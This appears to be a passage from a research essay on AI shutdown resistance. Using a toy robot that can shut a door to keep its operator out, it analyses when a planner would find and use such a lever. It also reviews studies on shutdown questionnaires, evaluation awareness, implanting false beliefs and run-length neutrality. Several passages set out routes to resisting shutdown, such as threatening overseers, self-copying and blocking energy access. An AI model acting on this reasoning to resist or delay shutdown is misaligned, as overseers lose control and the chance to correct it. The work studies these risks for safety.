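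The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the shutdown exchange included, their average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat. These estimates don't measure what the tested models believed.

A more basic limitation for the robot's case is that the test begins after a request has arrived. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges that an agent would count as fully compliant if it stopped its operator from ever making a request. The robot's door works at that earlier stage, by keeping the operator out.

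### Separating forecasts from motives

None of these experiments can show that a model never used a comparable lever in training, because the full training data aren't public. A developer may have trained a model on tasks with time limits or token budgets that some of its actions could extend. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model that resists shutdown learned how from its own experience or from text. Part of the answer is known for Cullen and colleagues' models, because their fine-tuning let them choose longer trajectories.

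A model's choices also depend on both its predictions and its motives. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), models had to answer either KEEP or STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. According to the paper, a preference for KEEP doesn't show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. The paper examines whether researchers can shift the model's answers towards STOP by altering its internal activity, without affecting its answers on other tasks. If they can, the altered model might still make the same predictions about shutdown as before.

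The same paper cites questionnaires by Perez and colleagues (2023), in which models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. This change could reflect a different attitude to shutdown, a better grasp of what would delay it, or just a different way of answering questionnaires.

Researchers could test forecasts separately by combining the method of *Connecting the Dots* with the robot's room. They would invent a device with a meaningless name, so no earlier text could describe its effects, and fine-tune a language model on scattered logs from other robots, some with the device on and some with it off. In one version of the logs, the device would lower the hazard from 0.1 to 0.02. In the other, it would do nothing. The model would never operate the device in training.

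After training, the researchers could ask the model how likely a run is to end at the next step with the device on. Its answer might not match the forecast that guides its actions, so they would also need to test a choice that depends on this hazard but doesn't affect it, such as the robot's earlier choice about whether to back up its work. A backup is worthwhile at a hazard of 0.1 but not at 0.02. If the model stops making backups when the device is on, but only after training on the logs where the device worked, it has learned what the device does, whether or not it would ever switch the device on to keep running.

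## When a planner would find and use a lever

Even if the robot's model correctly forecasts a hazard of 0.02 behind the shut door, the robot may leave the door open. Its planner may never evaluate shutting it, may assign that action too low a chance of success, or may avoid it because it is unfamiliar. Shutting the door to delay shutdown also requires an objective that favors a longer run.

### Whether the planner considers the action

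So far, shutting the door has taken no time. Suppose instead that the robot must take three particular actions in a row to shut it, with ten actions available at each step, and that the door has no effect until the robot has completed all three. The total cost is still 1.

An exhaustive planner scores every possible sequence of actions. It has to look at least ten steps ahead to score pulling this lever above leaving it alone, because over a shorter period the extra survival is worth less than 1. There are ten billion ten-step sequences. Many planners therefore look only a few steps ahead and then add an estimate of the value of the situation they reach. If the robot learned those estimates from runs with the door open, its estimate for a room with the door shut may leave out the value of the longer run that would follow.

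A planner that samples action sequences at random will draw the right first three actions once in 1,000 tries. If it samples 256 sequences each time it plans, it has about a 23% chance of including such a sequence. If it plans again at every step, the chance over ten steps is about 92%. This is an upper limit on how often the robot would start to shut the door, because the whole sequence must also score higher than the others sampled.

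Search guided by a learned policy is much less likely to find the lever. If the policy has learned to leave the door alone and gives each of the three actions a probability of 0.01, the sequence comes up once in a million samples, or about once in 3,900 rounds of planning. Even at that rate, 10,000 robots that each planned ten times would sample it about 26 times in total. The policy would rule the sequence out only if it gave one of the actions a probability of exactly zero.

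Some planners sample plans, keep the best and then sample more plans like those. This helps when doing part of a good plan already scores better than doing none of it. A half-shut door still lets the operator in, so the first two actions toward shutting it don't improve the score, and the search can't build on them.

Better forecasts don't remove this obstacle. In Pandya's experiments, for example, the extra data trained the model that scored plans but not the policy that proposed them.

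The search is easier for an agent that plans in words. It can treat "shut the door" as a single option, and a language model may suggest it because people in its training text shut doors. Thornley lists other ways capable agents might resist shutdown, such as threatening their overseers, copying themselves to new servers or blocking access to their energy source. An agent can propose any of these in a few words, even if carrying it out takes many steps.

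### How likely the door must be to work

Once the planner considers the door, it has to weigh the chance that shutting it helps. Let p be the probability that the door works. If all future reward counts equally, shutting the door pays when p is above 0.025, as calculated earlier. This threshold rises if the planner gives less weight to later rewards:

| How the planner counts future reward | Expected gain from a working door, before the cost | Shutting the door pays if p is above |
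|---|---|---|
| All steps equally | 40 | 0.025 |
| Discount factor of 0.997 | 33.9 | 0.030 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Next 16 steps only | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| Next 6 steps only | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Next 5 steps only | 0.71 | Never pays |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. An agent that plans over a long period needs much less evidence that a lever works before using it.

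These thresholds assume that the planner averages the total rewards predicted by M0, in which the door doesn't work, and M1, in which it does. A single network may instead blend the two into one hazard, 0.1 − 0.08p. The robot then shuts the door only if that hazard is below 1/11, which requires p above about 0.114. The blended forecast undervalues the door because it applies the same doubt at every step, even though a door that works will keep working.

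A developer could lower p by training with a disconnected door. By the earlier likelihood calculation, five runs behind such a door typically reduce p from 0.5 to about 0.015, which is below the undiscounted threshold. Four runs reduce it only to about 0.033, which is still above that threshold. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single typical run is enough to bring p below the corresponding threshold.

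But only the door's effect in the new room matters in deployment. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the door failed in training only because the operator had another entrance. More runs in the training room can't change this estimate, because the door has no effect there under either explanation. In a room without the other entrance, p is about 0.05, and the robot shuts the door.

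The developer could also penalize use of the lever more heavily. If the penalty for shutting the door were 10, the threshold would be 0.25, and at a penalty of 40 or more the robot would gain nothing by shutting the door, even if it knew the door worked. But the developer has to know about a lever to penalize its use.

### Levers that exist only in the model

A planner chooses the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates. A small error is enough to create a false lever. If the true hazard behind a useless door is 0.1, shutting the door looks worthwhile when the model forecasts a hazard below 1/11, which takes an error of only about 0.009.

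Suppose the robot has many useless levers, and using any of them reduces its reward by 1. For each lever, it estimates the hazard after use as the share of recorded steps that ended a run. With 500 recorded steps per lever, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.013, so about a quarter of the levers will look worth using. With 10,000 steps per lever, only about one in 800 will, but a planner that compares 1,000 levers will still find about one of these on average.

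A more thorough search therefore finds more false levers as well as more real ones. Pandya's planner showed the same kind of selection, predicting about nine times as much progress as its chosen plans achieved. The errors can be larger for untried levers, because no data limit them. These chance errors produce false levers in addition to those that come from relying on a warning light or some other sign of shutdown.

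If the model keeps learning, the robot will correct some of these errors by acting on them. It shuts the useless door, the operator still comes, and the forecast rises towards 0.1. The opposite error, forecasting that a working door is useless, can last much longer because the planner has no reason to shut the door and so collects no evidence against the forecast.

A false lever wastes the robot's effort without delaying shutdown, but it can still serve as a warning to the developer. A robot that shuts a door because it wrongly expects this to keep it running longer would probably also shut a door that really did delay shutdown.

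### Planners that avoid or seek unfamiliar actions

Agents that learn from fixed records can't find their errors by trying actions, so designers often make them avoid unfamiliar ones. Two methods from 2020, MOReL and MOPO, apply this idea to learned world models. MOPO subtracts from the predicted reward at each step a penalty that grows with the model's estimated uncertainty. MOReL trains several networks and treats a situation and action as unknown if their predictions of the result differ too much. Planning then treats the action as leading to a permanent state with a very low reward. A robot that used MOReL and recognised the shut door as unknown would plan as though shutting it ended the run badly. Later methods extend the idea to other kinds of uncertainty. Pace and colleagues, for example, also penalise uncertainty from hidden confounding.

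A single penalty of 10 increases the reward lost by shutting the door from 1 to 11, and raises the undiscounted threshold from 0.025 to 11/40, or 0.275. A penalty at every step can be more effective, because the total penalty grows with the length of the run. If the robot lost 0.78 for each step behind the shut door, shutting a door that was certain to work would give it a total of 50 × 0.22 − 1 = 10, the same as leaving the door open. A planner that maximised its worst-case expected reward would also leave the door open whenever it considered M0 possible, since shutting the door yields only 9 in M0.

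This protection depends on detecting that the action is unfamiliar. If all the networks forecast a hazard of 0.02 because they represent doors in the same way, their agreement makes the forecast look reliable. An observed lever may also go unpenalised, because the data contain other robots using it. Pessimism also favours whatever was normal in training, so a robot that always worked behind a shut door would be penalised for opening it.

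Exploration bonuses have the opposite effect. They add to the predicted value of unfamiliar actions so that the agent tries them. A bonus of more than 1 would make the robot shut the door even if it were sure that the door was useless. The bonus that Tennenholtz and colleagues give to rarely tried actions could work this way.

The robot might also experiment without a bonus. If one trial were enough to show whether the door works, and the robot cared about 100 later runs in which it could use the answer, shutting the door would be worthwhile for any p above about 0.00025. One trial is rarely enough, though, and a robot that cared only about its current run would not have this reason to experiment.

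### Whether a longer run is worth more

The robot earns a reward of 1 per step, so a planner that adds up its reward will favour a longer run. But an agent may instead learn a goal during training, and training won't fully determine that goal if the agent can't influence when a run ends.

Suppose the robot has a discount factor of 0.9 and attaches some value K to being switched off. If its training room had no door, or a disconnected one, K added the same amount to the value of every action, so robots with K = 0 and K = 10 would have behaved identically. In deployment, where the door works, shutting it gains a net 2.2 from later work but loses about 0.32K because shutdown comes later. The robot therefore shuts the door if K is below about 6.9, as with K = 0, and leaves it open if K is higher, as with K = 10.

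*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* also starts from the fact that many goals are compatible with an agent's behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, if the coin is always at the end of the level in training, the agent may learn either to go for the coin or to go to the end. An agent that learned to go to the end will ignore a coin placed somewhere else.

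The theorem about shutdown relies on swapping rewards between situations the agent never visited. For example, an agent in a new building might be able to switch itself off or stay permanently in one of four rooms. Its goal gives a reward of 10 for being off and 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the rooms. The agent receives the reward for being off once, but receives a room's reward at every step it stays there. With a discount factor of 0.6, staying in a room is worth 2.5 times its reward. The best room is therefore worth 7.5, which is less than 10, so the agent switches itself off.

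If we swap the 10 with the reward for any one of the rooms, that room is worth 25 and the agent stays on. The swapped goal fits the agent's training just as well, because the agent never visited any of these places in training. There are four such swaps for each goal that favours shutdown, so if all these goals are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown at least four times in five.

The proof assumes that rewards aren't negative, that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any situation it visited in training, and that the shutdown state is new. The robot doesn't meet the last two conditions, because it could reopen its door and it was switched off many times in training. But the example with K shows that its attitude to shutdown can still be undetermined.

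Thorstad objects to the assumption that all the compatible goals are equally likely. A person who finds someone's pet albino snake unattended will probably walk away, even if they have never seen one before. Listing other options, such as stealing the snake or using it to scare children, hardly makes walking away less likely. Thorstad argues that current AI agents also learn features such as theft and danger and apply them to new cases. An agent could learn from other situations that it should honour shutdown requests.

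This is a strong objection to treating 4/5 as the probability that an agent will avoid shutdown. But it is less reassuring about uninfluenceable termination. An agent that never had to choose between allowing and delaying shutdown can't have learned from such choices to honour it. It would have to learn this from something else, such as text or training in obedience. If it generalised only from being rewarded for work, it might learn that more work is better. Thorstad accepts that developers might improve safety by including ample experience of shutdown requests in training.

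Thorstad also argues that a person's request to shut down can change how an agent values continuing, because the request is evidence that continuing might do serious harm. An agent that cares about avoiding that harm may prefer to stop, even if it would otherwise have preferred to keep running.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that is unsure whether its planned action is good for a person. The robot can act, switch itself off, or let the person decide. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting without asking has an expected value of 4. If the person is always right, letting them decide has an expected value of 9, because they will stop the harmful action. If the person makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, letting them decide has an expected value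 of only 3.4, so the robot acts without asking.

This reason to defer doesn't apply to the robot with the door. It knows that each step of work is worth 1, and its operator comes at random, so a visit isn't evidence that the robot should stop.

### Making the agent believe it has no influence

A developer might accept that the agent values longer runs and try to keep it from believing that any lever works. Wängberg and colleagues list a related approach, called "ignorance", in which the agent cannot learn that it might be shut down or altered. Uninfluenceable termination instead produces an agent that knows it will be shut down but thinks its actions don't affect when.

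If the robot gave M1 a probability of exactly zero, no evidence could raise it, but even a very small probability can rise quickly. Suppose p starts at 0.001, and the robot happens to shut a working door to keep out a draught. Two typical runs behind the door would raise p to about 0.14, well above the undiscounted threshold of 0.025. The robot would then have a reason to shut the door to delay shutdown.

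Research on implanting false beliefs in language models suggests that whether this remedy works depends on the belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, such as articles and textbooks, that treated a false claim as true. The models often applied the claim to related tasks and defended it against another model over four turns of debate. When the researchers only stated the claim in a prompt, the models often abandoned it under pressure.

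Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile even after training on documents. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used that law in physics problems, but it could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that made it. An agent might be similarly inconsistent about shutdown, answering that it has no influence over it while planning as if it did.

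It might be hard to implant the belief that no action could ever delay shutdown in a language model that has already learned what locks and backup copies do. A narrower belief, for example that this robot's operator uses a remote switch, would probably be easier to implant, but it would rule out only the door and similar levers. The model might still predict that persuading the operator not to press the switch would delay shutdown.

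Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to accept any claim placed in a special section of its prompt. After training on 10,000 claims, the model used claims it hadn't been trained on, without citing the prompt, in 86% of its answers to simple questions about them, up from 9% before training. But when a user challenged its answers, it held to the claims less often than models trained on documents about each claim.

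Thornley also argues for avoiding false beliefs because they might distort an agent's other beliefs. An agent certain that shutdown was impossible might change its view of physics to fit. Sutradhar and Roger found some evidence of wider damage. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Their own method mostly avoided this, but the beliefs it produced were easier to dislodge.

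A developer could instead leave the forecast alone and train the agent to dislike using levers. For the robot, a dislike equivalent to an extra penalty of 39 would cancel the benefit of a working door. But *The Shutdown Problem* warns that an agent may learn to avoid only the methods it met in training, and later discover others. Uninfluenceable termination makes this training difficult because the agent never succeeds in delaying shutdown, so the developer has no successful attempts to penalise.

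### Neutrality about the length of a run

Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent can know that a lever works. The argument that it won't resist shutdown depends on two further claims. The first is that a competent agent doesn't give up resources to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, if you have no preference among the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel, you won't bribe the owner to favour one. The second is that resisting shutdown almost always uses resources the agent could use for its other goals.

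In the robot's case, a run of any given length n earns n with the door open and n − 1 with it shut. A neutral robot leaves the door open because that earns more at every length. It does so whatever the value of p, even if it is certain that the door works, so learning more about the door doesn't change the choice.

This argument depends on resistance lowering the robot's total. If shutting the door also kept out a draught and made the robot's work more productive, the total might be higher for every length, and a neutral robot would shut it. Thornley gives the example of an agent that builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its shutdown button. He suggests having several independent ways to shut an agent down, since it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

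The main objection is that a neutral agent also ignores effects people care about when those effects are on the length of its run. Suppose the robot could earn 1.1 per step by working dangerously, but doing so raised the hazard to 0.5. Its expected total would fall from 10 to 2.2, but a neutral robot would still work dangerously, because 1.1 per step is better than 1 for a run of any given length.

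Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless in this way. In his example, an agent steals to earn slightly more immediately, although this makes early shutdown very likely and puts a much larger later gain at risk. He replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the harm, so they get repeated chances to correct it. That is a good reply if the harm is reversible, but shutting the agent down may not undo a serious accident.

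Thorstad makes a related objection about performance. In the grid worlds with a shutdown-delay button, a neutral agent uses the button only some of the time, and the grid can be designed so that it gives up any number of coins as a result. The training is meant to make the agent give up that gain when a lever delays shutdown against the operator's wishes. But the loss is a disadvantage when users would want the agent to secure more time, for instance by asking for an extension.

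Neutral agents can still plan ahead. Thornley extends neutrality with a rule that scores each option by adding up its value for each possible run length, ignoring how likely the option makes each length. Suppose one investment pays 1 immediately and another pays 3 at the second step. If the run may last one step or two, the first scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

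The case is harder when an agent treats surviving as evidence about its own abilities. In a variant of Thornley's paperclip example, allowing shutdown still yields 1 paperclip in a one-step run and 3 in a two-step run, and resisting still yields none in a one-step run. But the agent now thinks that only a powerful agent could resist and survive, and that a powerful agent would make 10 paperclips in a two-step run. Allowing shutdown is no longer better at every run length, so basic neutrality doesn't settle the choice. If the extended rule gives the two lengths equal weight, it favours resisting by 10 to 4.

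Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. A neutral agent would therefore prefer to put very little effort into resisting, and would rarely succeed. He also expects this effect to shrink as the agent learns more about its own abilities. The example matters for untried levers because an agent that has never used its abilities to delay shutdown is likely to be unsure of them.

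A neutral agent behaves much like an agent that believes it has no influence over shutdown. But if the second agent discovers a working lever, it loses its false belief and with it the reason to leave the lever alone. A neutral agent can make the same discovery without changing what it does. However, the developer has to train a neutral agent with choices between runs of different lengths, which are impossible if the agent can't influence when a run ends.

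The agent's neutrality must also extend from the levers in training to levers it discovers later. Thornley expects neutrality to generalise better than a dislike of resisting shutdown, because neutrality is simpler and doesn't require the agent to learn what people count as resistance. Cullen and colleagues' tests on a new kind of prompt offer some support for this, but none of the tests included a lever that the agent had to find for itself.
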